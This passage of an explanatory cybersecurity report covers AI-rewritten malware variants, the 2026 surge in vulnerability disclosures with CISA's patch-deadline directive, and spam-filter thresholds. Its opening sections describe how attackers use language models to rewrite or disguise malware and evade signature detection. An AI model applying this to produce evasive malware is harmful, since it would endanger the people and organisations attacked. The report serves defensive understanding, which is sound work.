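The main reason is that attackers automate packing. A packer compresses or encrypts a program and adds code to restore it when it runs. An attacker's server can repack the same malware for every download, so each victim receives a file with a new hash. Microsoft reported in 2017 that 96% of the malware files its Windows antivirus blocked had appeared only once, on a single computer. A hash added after such a sighting will probably never match anything again. Attackers also recompile their programs after small changes, as FunkSec's developer did. In Unit 42's data, the 12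 files that reached customers' computers belonged to only five families, and seven of the files were FunkSec.

Before AI, attackers could already give malware a new hash with almost no effort. But repacking leaves the program inside unchanged, and emulation can reveal it. AI could make a larger difference by making it easy to rewrite the program itself, which previously took an author as skilled as Simile's.

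### How much AI-written variants differ

Hortea and colleagues tested this with their 200 AI-written versions of a data-stealing program. Separate modules found, encrypted and sent files, and a fourth joined them together. The program was written in Lua, a small scripting language that can run directly from source text, so the researchers could compare the model's code without a compiler altering it.

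For each of the first three modules, one instance of the model wrote the code and another tested it. An ordinary Python program then ran the complete payload in an isolated environment with a dummy server, decrypted the files the server received and compared them with the originals. All 200 versions in the analysis had passed this check, so none of the variety among them comes from broken code.

In the researchers' terms, the 100 versions written from the task description alone form the inherent condition, and the 100 written with the added history form the explicit condition. The history summarised the earlier designs without including their full code.

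They used two measures of how different the versions were. For structural distance, they turned each program into a tree that represents its grammar, counted the changes needed to turn one tree into another, and scaled the result from 0 (identical) to 1. For semantic distance, they used a trained model that converts code into a list of numbers, so that programs that do similar things should get similar numbers.

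They then applied a clustering method that groups programs with enough close neighbours and labels the rest as noise. Malware analysts use clustering to sort incoming files into families, so that analysing one file helps them understand the others in its family.

| Part of the program | Mean structural distance, description only | Mean structural distance, with history | Share labelled noise, with history |
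|---|---|---|---|
| Finding files | 0.35 | 0.38 | 93% |
| Encrypting them | 0.38 | 0.43 | 88% |
| Sending them | 0.24 | 0.26 | 2% |
| Joining the parts | 0.085 | 0.38 | 90% |

Much of the variety appeared without being requested. With the description alone, 91% of the file-finding modules already counted as noise. The history made the largest difference to the joining script, which without it had followed nearly the same template all 100 times. With the description alone, 89 of the 100 encryption modules used the same classic design, a Feistel network, but with the history added, all 100 had different architectures.

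The sending module's 2% is not comparable with its 81% in the first condition. The researchers chose the distance that counted as "close" separately for each group, and it was seven times as wide in the second condition. The result for the joining script is more convincing, because its share of noise rose from zero to 90% even though the chosen distance also widened.

The semantic measure gave nearly the opposite result. In the explicit condition, the versions of each of the first three modules formed a single cluster. Hortea and colleagues regard this as a problem for defenders, because models of this kind can't tell the variants apart. But a defender who only wants to recognise the family doesn't need to tell them apart, and might benefit from the clustering. That benefit depends on whether harmless programs that search, encrypt or send files would fall into the same clusters, which the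 experiment didn't test.

### The signature that caught every version

The researchers also looked for signatures made of one to ten consecutive words and symbols in the code. They ignored runs made up only of Lua's own vocabulary, because harmless programs would contain them too. For the sending module and the joining script, a single run was enough to match all 100 versions in each condition, at every length. The other two modules needed at most three runs. Every complete payload includes a joining script, so one signature could catch them all, even though clustering by structure had mostly failed.

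This is strong evidence that highly varied code can still share features that a signature can easily match. It is weaker evidence that defenders would find those features in practice. The researchers chose the best signature after seeing all 100 versions, whereas an analyst with only the first captured file would have to guess which parts will recur. They report no test on harmless Lua programs, so the false-positive rate is unknown. Because the shared names and headers came largely from the researchers' prompts, another attacker's prompts would probably produce different ones. A defender might therefore need at least one signature for each attacker's generator, though that would still be far fewer than one for each file.

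The reported costs of $0.41 and $0.73 per working version assume a discount for text the model has already processed. At list prices, the averages were $0.44 and $1.16. The history made the explicit condition use about five times as much text, but it rarely caused the model to fail. A run without corrections took seven calls to the model, and runs averaged 7.5 calls with the description alone and 7.9 with the history.

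These costs also appear to leave out the testing. The cost breakdown covers 419 and 447 calls, exactly the numbers made by the instances that wrote the code, while the testing instances made another 326 and 344. If a testing call costs as much as a writing call, the true costs are a little over three quarters higher, which is still about two dollars per version at most.

Small models that an attacker could run privately did badly. The researchers tried seven, with between 20 million and 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on the file-finding module alone. The five smallest never produced working code in 19,771 attempts. The second largest succeeded in 0.5% of its attempts, and the largest in 5.1% (126 of 2,480). The largest model's versions differed from one another more than Claude's did, but the researchers attribute this to errors such as stray prose and calls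 to functions that don't exist.

Hortea and colleagues conclude that attackers still need leading commercial models. The test doesn't establish this, because many freely downloadable models have far more than 1.5 billion parameters. If one of those is good enough, an attacker could avoid the price per call and the risk that a provider will notice and close the account.

The researchers deliberately excluded behavioural detection, which is the most important omission. They counted a version as successful if it worked and differed from earlier ones, and didn't test the versions against commercial antivirus products. Every version had to find files, encrypt them and send them out, so a detector that looks for this sequence might catch most versions, but it might also flag backup software.

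The experiment also leaves open how much would stay constant in a program written in one piece, and whether other languages, models or kinds of malware would give similar results.

The findings suggest a change to the Pyramid of Pain. Bianco rated losing a tool as challenging for attackers because they have to find or build a replacement and learn to use it. For a simple program like this one, AI cut the cost of a replacement to a dollar or two. The procedure at the top of the pyramid was the same in all 200 versions, so detection at that level should lose less value as rewriting becomes cheaper.

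### AI-written malware in real use

Attackers have begun to use this kind of rewriting, though mostly as an experiment. In November 2025 Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first malware families it had seen that call a language model while they run. One of them, PROMPTFLUX, had Google's Gemini model rewrite its script every hour to avoid antivirus detection, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). A defender who blocked each version by its hash would have needed 24 new hashes a day for a single infection.

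The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes another family, HONESTCUE, which requests source code from Gemini, compiles it and runs it in memory. This stage of the attack therefore leaves no file on the disk for a scanner to examine. The prompt written into the malware and its necessary contact with Gemini could both serve as clues, but neither is very specific. The prompt looks harmless on its own, and a rule against contacting Gemini would block a lot of legitimate software. Google's analysts judged that HONESTCUE was probably the work of one person or a small group still testing the idea. They had seen no AI technique in malware that fundamentally changed the threat.

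By May, the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) listed four malware families that used AI to disguise themselves, though it still described this use of AI as often experimental. Two of them, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, had already been used against Ukrainian organisations, in attacks that Google linked to Russia. Both hid their malicious code among large amounts of AI-written code that did nothing useful, the same basic trick that Washburn's virus had used in 1990. LONGSTREAM's decoy code checked the computer's daylight-saving setting 32 times, and code this repetitive can itself become a clue for detectors.

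The use of AI in PROMPTSPY, Android spyware covered in the same report, could matter more for behavioural detection. PROMPTSPY sends Gemini a description of the screen and carries out the taps and swipes the model sends back. The order of its actions can therefore vary with the phone and the attacker's goal, whereas rewritten code usually behaves as before. Google found no apps containing PROMPTSPY in its official store, and Android's built-in protection blocks the known versions.

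In November 2026 Google reported that attackers were letting AI agents carry out whole stages of intrusions. According to *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026), Google considers the methods unchanged and sees their speed and scale as the new difficulty. Several of the groups use the same freely available frameworks. Google says that for now these "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces in network traffic and code that make them easier to catch. A detection rule for one popular framework can therefore cover many unrelated attackers. Google expects the frameworks to become stealthier as they and the underlying models improve.

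There is little published evidence that AI has forced defenders to adopt new detection methods. Unit 42 collected 405 malware samples with some connection to AI, but only 12 had appeared on its customers' computers. Most of the others were demonstrations, security tests or ordinary malware with the name of an AI product attached. The company's existing methods detected all 12. In a separate assessment, Unit 42 found that attackers were mainly applying AI to techniques they already used.

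These findings come from a company that sells detection products. Its records from customers' computers end in June 2025, before Google had described any of the families above. Its collection contains only files that someone had already recognised as malware and connected with AI, so it can't show how much AI-written malware goes unnoticed. Google also has only a partial view, because it can see when malware calls Gemini but not when an attacker writes variants with a model on a private machine and releases only the finished files.

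## Deciding which flaws to patch first when there are too many

A malware analyst who picks the right feature can cover thousands of files with one signature. Software makers can rarely save work this way, because a patch usually repairs a single vulnerability. Organisations that install patches can get hundreds of repairs in one update, but they still have to decide which updates to install first, and in 2026 the number of known flaws grew much faster than forecasters expected.

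### From disclosure to a patched machine

Someone who finds a flaw normally reports it privately to the software's maintainers, who confirm the flaw and then write, test and release a patch. The maintainers usually disclose the flaw at about the same time, and one of several hundred authorised organisations gives it a CVE number.

Reports can pile up before anyone has confirmed them. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the curl project, which maintains a widely used data transfer program, changed its procedure for this reason on 26 October. The project now accepts reports of low and medium severity only as public posts and keeps its private channel for the serious ones. More than 90% of the reports it had received in recent years fell below "high" severity. Curl's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, attributed the change to a wave of reports, many from people using AI tools. Public posts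 let more volunteers help with the repair, but attackers can read them too.

The next delay can come at the US National Vulnerability Database. Its analysts add a severity score and a list of affected products to CVE entries, and many security tools use these details to match flaws to machines. The standards institute NIST, which runs the database, used to try to do this for every entry. Its analysts processed nearly 42,000 in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but the catalogue gained about 48,000. In April 2026, NIST stopped trying to cover every entry (NIST, 2026). It now concentrates on flaws that could do widespread damage and lists the rest without adding these details. It also moved its backlog from before March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled".

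Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) quotes the NIST computer scientist Harold Booth, who told a conference, "Our ability to keep up is just not there." The backlog never included flaws that attackers were known to be using, because NIST had always processed those first. But NIST concedes that its new criteria may miss other high-impact flaws. An organisation that uses less common software may now have to get the details from the maker or work them out itself, so some of the work NIST saved will fall to others.

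Once an organisation learns of a flaw, it has to find every machine that runs the affected software. Incomplete inventories delay this search, particularly when the flawed code is a component of another product. Security teams count each combination of flaw and machine as an instance, so one flaw on 1,000 laptops makes 1,000 instances. The team then ranks the flaw against everything else it has to fix. It tries the patch on a few machines, because updates sometimes break other software, then gets permission for the change, installs the patch everywhere and checks that it worked.

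Any of these steps can take days. A committee may approve changes only once a week, a factory may be unable to restart a system during working hours, and a laptop that is switched off can't receive updates. NIST's guide to patch management in large organisations treats patching as preventive maintenance. As with other maintenance, people notice the work and disruption immediately but don't see the problems it prevents.

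### The surge of 2026

Google Threat Intelligence Group counted 5,045 newly disclosed vulnerabilities in January 2026 and 10,740 in August (Greig, 2026, *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*). Other trackers found similar growth but different totals. The security company VulnCheck's total passed 100,000 on 13 November, while the website CVE.ICU showed 97,664 the next morning. Gamblin (2026, *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*) counted 4,283 for January, about 15% fewer than Google. Such differences arise partly because trackers date vulnerabilities differently. Gamblin uses the day a record enters the CVE catalogue, which can be long after the flaw was disclosed.

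The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association of people who handle security incidents, forecasts the number of CVEs each year. In February its central estimate for 2026 was 59,427, with a 90% range from 30,012 to 117,673, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026). FIRST raised the estimate to about 66,000 in June, according to the *Cybersecurity Monthly Report (June 2026)* (2026) from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs. The total passed that number in September. If disclosures continue at August's rate, the year will end at about 117,000, close to the top of FIRST's February range.

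Some of the growth reflects better record-keeping. Gamblin found that GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, issued 4,313 CVE numbers from January to April, up from 785 in the same months of 2025. That increase accounted for more than half of all growth in the period, and GitHub had already listed many of the flaws under its own numbering. VulnCheck's total rose from 26 to 837, partly because it numbered flaws that no other organisation had claimed.

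This explanation fits the spring better than the autumn. By November, VulnCheck's Josh Bressers was attributing most of the flood to people searching for flaws with AI, according to Cornelißen. VulnCheck credited Anthropic with only 442 of the year's CVEs, or about 0.5%, so most of the AI-assisted discoveries must come from many other researchers and companies. The catalogue also understates flaws in the small, single-use programs that AI assistants now write. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) points out that these flaws may never get a CVE number.

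Microsoft's monthly releases grew even faster than the catalogue. A year earlier, the company had averaged around 100 fixes a month, according to Krebs (2026) in *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities*. It released more than 600 in July, about 900 in September, more than 1,400 in October and 1,093 in November. Krebs puts the year's total at more than 5,100, while Greig (2026), in *Microsoft's Patch Tuesday surpasses 1,000 bugs for second month in a row*, cites a count of more than 5,160. Counts of Microsoft's fixes often differ a little because only some include flaws that Microsoft repaired earlier in the month, flaws in cloud services that need no action from customers, and flaws in Google's browser code that Microsoft's Edge browser shares.

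These counts measure the work of Microsoft's engineers much better than the work of its customers. Windows updates are cumulative, so installing the latest one also installs all the earlier repairs for that version. An administrator who had one Windows update to install in November 2025 also had one in November 2026, even though the later update contained many more repairs. More repairs mean more code that could break something, so testing may take longer, but nowhere near ten times as long.

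### How far behind defenders are

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV), the flaws that attackers have used and that defenders have most reason to fix. Verizon's annual study of data breaches found that more than 13,000 organisations fully fixed only 26% of their KEV flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and that the median time to do so rose from 32 days to 43. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that the data predate the surge in AI-assisted discovery, so AI can't be the main reason for the decline.

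Organisations in Verizon's data fixed 63.7 million instances of flaws in 2025, about 30% more than in 2024, according to Security Point Break (2026). But the total number of instances rose by 78%, from 296 million to 527 million. If these counts cover the same kinds of flaws, the share that defenders fixed fell from about 17% to 12%. We would expect this pattern from teams working beyond their capacity, and it resembles the overloaded queues that Stucke found at Apache and Mozilla.

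Others think the totals exaggerate the problem. Wilson (2026) argues in *Bug count sounds impressive... but means little* that the number of bugs in an update is a misleading measure because some bugs are much easier to exploit than others. VulnCheck estimates that attackers exploit about 1.4% of catalogued vulnerabilities. Chris Goettl of the software company Ivanti told Krebs that CISA had added only 217 flaws to the KEV catalogue in 2026, a year in which about 95,000 received CVE numbers. When Microsoft released fixes for 1,093 flaws in November, it knew of attacks on only one of them. Trend Micro (2026) found that the share of vulnerabilities rated critical had roughly halved as the total grew, so the number of critical flaws would be about the same if the total had doubled.

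Gamblin tested this argument on the new entries from GitHub and VulnCheck. He counted an entry as needing prompt action if it was in the KEV catalogue or a forecasting system gave it more than a 10% chance of exploitation. He projected that only 47 of GitHub's 7,773 entries between May and December would qualify, and 22 of VulnCheck's 3,027. He concludes that volume is not the same as burden. FIRST reached a similar view in June. It expected work to roughly double for teams that maintain code but stay steady for teams that patch running systems.

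These percentages are less reassuring than they look. Attackers may start using a flaw months after its disclosure, so the share for recent flaws will rise. The catalogues also have different rules. VulnCheck's lists 1,363 exploited flaws for 2026, about six times as many as CISA added. Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks exploitation, deliberately does not calculate exploited flaws as a share of published ones. The number of published flaws has grown partly because more organisations can now issue CVE numbers, which lowers the percentage without making anyone safer.

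Google's count of exploited flaws avoids the problem with percentages because it doesn't depend on how many harmless entries the catalogue contains. In the first eight months of 2026, Google found 141 newly disclosed vulnerabilities that attackers had used, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The monthly average rose by two-thirds, from about 11 to about 18. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, gives Google's figure for the growth in exploitation as almost 100%, so the monthly averages may understate it. Better detection could account for some of the rise, but the rise is still hard to reconcile with FIRST's expectation that the number of flaws needing a quick response would stay flat.

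Eighteen flaws a month across all the world's software is still a small number, and any one organisation uses only some of that software, which makes Verizon's 26% more worrying. According to CyberScoop, the median organisation had 11 KEV flaws to patch before the latest rise, and organisations were already failing to fully fix most of them. Evidently, a defender who knows which dozen flaws matter most can still take weeks to fix them. The measure is strict, since an organisation that has patched 990 of its 1,000 machines would not count as having "fully" fixed a flaw, but an attacker may need only one of the ten unpatched machines.

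How much a large update helps depends on where the exploited flaws are. Goettl estimated that about four in ten of 2026's exploited vulnerabilities were in operating systems, browsers, server platforms and other software that continuous patching can cover quickly. Another 44% were in tools for remote access and IT management, or in edge devices, which connect an organisation's network to the internet. Many of these need separate updates and downtime. The products with the most bugs are therefore comparatively easy to update, but a large share of the attacks hit products that are harder to update.

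### How a patch can help an attacker

An attacker can compare a program before and after a patch to find the code that changed, work out what flaw the change fixes, and write an exploit for machines still running the old version. This used to take an expert days or weeks, but language models can now do much of the code reading.

Google's data suggest that attackers increasingly work this way. The company attributes the rise in exploitation in 2026 mainly to fast attacks on disclosed flaws, not to a flood of new zero-days. Its researchers think attackers may find it easier to have AI analyse patches, announcements and published demonstration code than to discover flaws of their own. The timing data are consistent with this possibility, but attackers also exploited disclosed flaws quickly before AI could help.

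One of Google's examples is a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. An AI agent from Hacktron AI found it without human direction, and BeyondTrust disclosed it in February. Google saw one group of attackers exploiting it within four days and five more within seven. The attackers stole data and installed further malware, including programs that mine cryptocurrency. AI had helped a defender find the flaw, but after the disclosure, customers who had not yet patched could be compromised in less than a week.

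VulnCheck puts the median time from a CVE's publication to exploitation at 120 days in 2025 and 80 days in the first half of 2026. The security company CrowdStrike found much shorter delays after the publication of a proof of concept, a working demonstration of the attack. In 88% of those cases, attacks began within 48 hours. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* cites an attacker who targeted government customers with a working exploit built nine hours after a critical flaw was disclosed, which is less time than many organisations need to call a meeting about approving a patch.

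The 80-day median for exploitation and Verizon's 43-day median for repairs support treating flaws very differently. A flaw with a published exploit may need a response within hours, while for most others several weeks' delay will probably do no harm. The gap between the medians doesn't show that the average defender patches a flaw more than a month before attackers exploit it, because attackers exploit half of the flaws in less than 80 days and organisations take longer than 43 days over half of their repairs. The figures also cover different sets of flaws and different years.

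### Severity scores and exploit prediction

Most organisations have ranked flaws by severity. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) gives each flaw a score from 0 to 10. The basic score depends on whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, how difficult the attack is, whether it requires an account or a mistake by a user, and how far it compromises the secrecy, accuracy and availability of data. Under recent versions, scores from 7 to 8.9 count as high and scores of 9 or more as critical.

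These properties rarely change, so the basic score is simple to use, but it doesn't show whether anyone is exploiting the flaw. The only vulnerability under attack in Microsoft's November release was in its email program, Outlook, and scored only 6.5. Microsoft rated 63 others in that release critical, and none of them had known attacks. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, recommends that security teams also consider evidence of exploitation, the exposure of the affected machines and the consequences for the business.

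The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which FIRST publishes, estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. Its statistical model learns from past attacks which features tend to come before exploitation, such as published exploit code, the type of flaw and the maker of the software. FIRST updates the scores daily, so a flaw's score can jump when an exploit appears. At the beginning of May 2026, about 330,000 CVEs had scores.

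Because the scores are probabilities, a defender can add them up. Suppose an organisation has 1,000 flaws to fix, of which ten have a 40% chance of exploitation and the other 990 have a 0.2% chance each:

- The ten high-scoring flaws should produce 10 × 0.4 = 4 exploited flaws in the next month.
- The remaining 990 should produce 990 × 0.002 = 2.

Fixing the first ten flaws removes two-thirds of the expected exploitation with 1% of the work, but it doesn't make the other 990 safe. If they are independent, the probability that attackers will exploit at least one of them is 1 − 0.998⁹⁹⁰, or about 86%. A defender therefore can't leave them forever, and needs a way to remove them in bulk with little effort.

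EPSS estimates the chance that a flaw will be attacked somewhere in the world. It doesn't measure whether attackers can reach a particular organisation's copy of the software, or how much damage an attack would do there. It is also trained on past attacks, so if AI makes it easy to write exploits for kinds of flaws that attackers used to ignore, the scores for those flaws will be too low until its training data includes enough new attacks.

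### The directive's four questions

On 10 June 2026, CISA ordered US federal civilian agencies to rank flaws in a new way. Its binding operational directive, *BOD 26-04* (2026), replaced two earlier orders that gave agencies 15 days to fix critical flaws on internet-facing systems and generally two weeks to fix anything in the KEV catalogue. One reason CISA gave was that attackers' use of AI may shorten the time between the release of a patch and exploitation of the flaw. The new deadlines apply from 7 December 2026, and FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, has set the same date for suppliers to adopt matching rules.

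The deadline for each flaw depends on four yes-or-no questions. CERT/CC's *HOW TO USE THE CISA RESPONSE TIMELINE SSVC DECISION TREE* defines them as follows:

- **Known exploitation:** Is the flaw in the KEV catalogue?
- **Public exposure:** Can untrusted people reach the affected machine over a public network such as the internet?
- **Automation:** Can attackers reliably automate the whole attack, from finding targets to exploiting them?
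- **Technical impact:** Does the attacker gain total control of the software, or access to all the information on the system? Anything less counts as partial.

CISA publishes the answers to all of these except public exposure, which each agency has to determine for its own machines. According to Automox, which sells patching software, an agency that can't tell whether a machine is exposed has to assume that it is. The time limit for patching starts when CISA adds the flaw to the KEV catalogue or when the agency finds it on one of its machines, whichever comes first.

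The sixteen possible combinations lead to five outcomes. Here is how the directive would treat five invented flaws, with invented severity scores for comparison:

| Flaw | CVSS | In KEV | Exposed | Automatable | Impact | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote-access gateway | 9.8 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |
| File-transfer server | 9.1 | No | Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days |
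| Email program on office laptops | 6.5 | Yes | No | No | Partial | 14 days |
| Public website that leaks some data | 5.3 | No | Yes | No | Partial | 60 days |
| Internal database | 8.8 | No | No | No | Total | Next major upgrade |

A ranking by severity alone would put the internal database flaw third, ahead of an email flaw that attackers are already using, but the directive puts it last. The directive's deadlines also change with circumstances. If the agency took the file-transfer server off the internet, the deadline for patching it would move from three days to 60. If attackers began to exploit the database flaw, the agency would have to patch it within 14 days instead of waiting for an upgrade.

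Taking the gateway off the internet would not change what the directive requires, because a KEV flaw that is automatable and gives total control must be fixed within three days, with a check for intruders, even on an internal machine. Automox wrongly states that such a flaw would move to a slower deadline. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) makes the opposite mistake and gives three days to every KEV flaw with total impact, although one that is neither exposed nor automatable gets 14. AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies* reports a rule from Chris Butera of CISA that does match the table, which is that a flaw meeting three or more of the criteria needs a fix within three days. For a flaw that meets fewer than three, the deadline depends more on which criteria it meets than on how many. A flaw that meets only the KEV criterion gets 14 days, while one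 that has only total impact can wait for the next upgrade.

CISA analysed the flaws at one large agency and found that about 1% needed a fix within three days, while over 60% could wait for an upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. If a team can handle 100 flaws a day and receives 120, deferring 60% would leave it with 48 a day, of which one or two would be urgent. Its backlog would stop growing, and about half its time would be free. This works only if the upgrades happen and each removes many flaws at once, as Windows updates do. If an agency kept postponing its upgrades, the deferred flaws would remain unfixed and accumulate.

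Other agencies may get less relief. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV catalogue, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them. Butera responds that CISA discussed the deadlines with several agencies and chose three days because 24 hours would have been too short. CISA's estimate also predates the largest monthly totals of 2026. The proportion of urgent flaws could rise even if the total stopped growing, because AI may let attackers automate attacks that now require a person. The deadline for an exposed flaw with total impact would drop from 14 days to three if attacks on it became automatable.

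Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, has warned that defenders of widely used internet-facing products have less and less time to wait for confirmed exploitation, according to Axios. The directive partly addresses this by giving agencies three days to fix an exposed flaw that has total impact and that attackers can exploit automatically, even if no one has exploited it yet. If exploiting such a flaw is hard to automate, the agency gets 14 days, although attackers began exploiting the BeyondTrust flaw after only four.

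The table also treats each flaw separately, but attackers often combine them. Of the flaws that Microsoft fixed in November, 535 let someone who already has limited access to a machine gain more. Many of these would get a late deadline on an internal computer, because an attacker can't reach them directly from outside. However, an intruder who has stolen an employee's password is already inside, and may need one of these flaws to gain more access. An agency that installs cumulative updates every month will close most of them anyway. The risk is greater for machines that agencies update only at major upgrades.

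### AI-written repairs and slow deployment

In August 2025, seven teams competed in the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Their systems searched open-source software for flaws and repaired them without human help. According to Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, the systems found 54 new vulnerabilities in four hours of computing. These were new to the systems, but the organisers had planted them in real programs as a test. DARPA reported that the systems repaired 43 of the 54, and also found 18 flaws nobody had planted and repaired 11 of those. The average cost was about $152 per task.

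This is good evidence that AI can repair flaws cheaply when a computer can check the result. A repair in the contest had to stop the demonstration attack and leave the program passing its tests. Maintainers also have to ask whether a repair removes the cause, slows the program down or changes behaviour that other software relies on. AI models have become much more capable since the contest, as Mozilla's 271 repairs in one version of Firefox show. The limits on writing patches will probably keep easing faster than the limits on installing them.

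Writing patches faster shortens only one part of the process. Suppose a software maker needs 10 days to write and release a patch, and a customer then needs 5 days to find the affected machines, 10 to test the patch and 25 to install it everywhere, for a total of 50 days. Using AI to cut the maker's part to one day would reduce the total to 41 days, while halving the customer's part would reduce it to 30. Verizon's 43 days mostly reflect the customer's part, so AI-written patches would do little to reduce them. Faster patches could even make matters worse for slow customers, because attackers could study each patch sooner.

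Some of the customer's work is already automatic. Browsers update themselves, and a software maker can send an update to 1% of users first, watch for crashes and then release it to everyone. AI could help elsewhere by identifying affected machines, writing tests and deciding which flaws an attacker can reach. Axios reports that some companies sell small language models for sorting flaws that are cheap enough to run all the time. Testing is harder to speed up. A maker can't try an update with every combination of software its customers use, so a hospital may need its own staff to check that its records system still works after an update. Installing the update may also require a restart, and writing the patch faster doesn't shorten that.

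When no patch is ready, an organisation can disconnect the software or block access to the flawed part. In November a researcher found more than 30 serious flaws in N-central, a tool that companies use to manage their computers remotely, and published demonstration code. N-able, which makes N-central, took offline all the copies it hosted and told other customers to turn off their servers, though it had no evidence that attackers had broken into any customer's system. The shutdown covered all the flaws at once, including any that nobody had found yet, but customers lost the use of the tool until N-able could restore it.

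deSouza (2026), in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, expects AI to make software harder to exploit than ever once developers use it routinely while writing code, with a dangerous period before then. Experts whom Axios consulted think that for the next two or three years attackers will gain from automation before defenders do. These are predictions from people with a professional interest in security, and they depend on how quickly organisations replace old equipment. A router that no longer receives updates will not benefit from better tools at the company that made it.

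The essay on Schneier on Security describes a more radical possibility, in which organisations use AI to find and patch flaws in products they have bought, without waiting for the makers. This would remove one source of delay and could protect products whose makers have stopped supporting them. But the customer would run a version that nobody else has tested, and the maker's next update might conflict with it. If such a patch shut down a hospital's records system, the hospital and the software maker would have to settle which of them was liable.

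## Limiting the harm that countermeasures do to legitimate users

A faulty countermeasure can shut down a hospital as effectively as an attack, and a defender who releases countermeasures more often has more chances to make such a mistake. Spam filtering is the simplest example of the problem. Every filter delivers some spam and blocks some legitimate mail, and a stricter filter usually delivers less spam but blocks more legitimate mail.

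### Filters that weigh words

Early filters relied on hand-written rules. In *A Plan for Spam*, the programmer Paul Graham (2002) found that looking for the single word "click" caught 79.7% of the spam in his collection but also flagged 1.2% of his legitimate mail. He spent about six months writing such rules, but the last few per cent of spam were very hard to catch, and stricter rules blocked more legitimate messages.

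Graham then wrote a program that worked out for itself which words mattered. It used about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones:

1. For each word, the program calculates *s*, the number of times it occurs per spam message, and *g*, the number of times it occurs per legitimate message.
2. The word's spam probability is *s* ÷ (*s* + 2*g*), kept between 0.01 and 0.99. Graham doubled *g* to make the filter less likely to block legitimate mail.
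3. When a message arrives, the program picks the 15 words whose probabilities are furthest from 0.5. It multiplies these probabilities together to get *A*, and multiplies the corresponding values of 1 − probability to get *B*.
4. The message's spam probability is *A* ÷ (*A* + *B*). If this is above 0.9, the program treats the message as spam.

"A Plan for Spam" doubles the word counts from legitimate mail to reduce false positives, so a word that occurs 200 times in the spam and 10 times in the legitimate mail gets a spam probability of 0.91 instead of 0.95. The filter also counts innocent words as evidence. In Graham's mail, "madam" scored 0.99 and "shortest" 0.047, so a message with only these two words would score 0.83 and reach the inbox.

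Graham's spam filter missed fewer than 5 in 1,000 spam messages and blocked no legitimate ones. However, he tested it only on his own mail, and in *Plan for Spam FAQ* he worried that this mail might be unusually easy to filter because much of it was about programming. Even blocking none of 4,000 new legitimate messages would be consistent with a true rate of blocking legitimate mail of up to about 0.075%.

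Graham also noticed that false positives become more dangerous as filters improve. People who find only spam in their spam folder stop checking it, so they miss the occasional legitimate message that ends up there.

### When to block a message

The right threshold depends on how much worse it is to lose a legitimate message than to receive spam. Let *p* be the probability that a message is spam, *c*_fp the cost of losing a legitimate message and *c*_fn the cost of delivering a spam one. Blocking the message costs (1 − *p*) × *c*_fp on average, and delivering it costs *p* × *c*_fn. Blocking is cheaper when *p* × *c*_fn is greater than (1 − *p*) × *c*_fp, which rearranges to:

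*p* > *c*_fp ÷ (*c*_fp + *c*_fn)

If losing a legitimate message is 99 times as bad as receiving spam, the filter should block a message only when the probability that it is spam is above 0.99. Graham's threshold of 0.9 implies that a lost message is nine times as bad, which fits his view that most users find it about ten times as bad.

A provider can set different thresholds for different actions. Moving a legitimate message to the spam folder does less harm than rejecting it, because the recipient may still find it. If moving it does 9 times as much harm as delivering a spam message, and rejecting it does 999 times as much, the thresholds are spam probabilities of 0.9 and 0.999.

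The formula works only if the probabilities are accurate. Graham's method treats each word as independent evidence, although words such as "sir" and "madam" tend to appear together, so it can count the same clue twice and give probabilities that are too extreme. Few of his messages scored near the middle, and he found that moving the threshold made little difference. A defender using the formula should therefore check whether 99% of the messages that score 0.99 are spam.

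Cheap variants can increase the harm to legitimate users even when a filter's threshold is set correctly. Suppose half of all mail is spam, and a certain kind of message is 50 times as common in spam as in legitimate mail. Such a message has a 98% chance of being spam, so a filter that blocks mail at 99% delivers it. If spammers then send ten times as much of every kind of spam, the chance rises to 99.8% and the filter blocks all messages of this kind, including legitimate ones whose senders have changed nothing.

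### How spammers adapted

Spammers misspelled suspicious words, broke them up with punctuation and added innocent ones. Graham expected his filter to cope with misspellings because it kept learning from the mail that users deleted as spam. A word with a zero in place of an "o" soon becomes stronger evidence of spam than the correct spelling, because legitimate senders hardly ever write it. Adding random words does little for spammers, because the filter counts only the 15 most telling words in a message. Words typical of the recipient's own mail are more effective. One spam message got past Graham's filter because it happened to mention several programming languages.

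*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models spam filtering as a game between a spammer and a defender. The spammer makes the cheapest changes that get a message past the filter, unless they would cost more than the delivered message is worth. The defender then builds a new filter that accounts for those changes. For each message, this filter estimates how likely it is that a spammer produced it by disguising a more obvious spam message.

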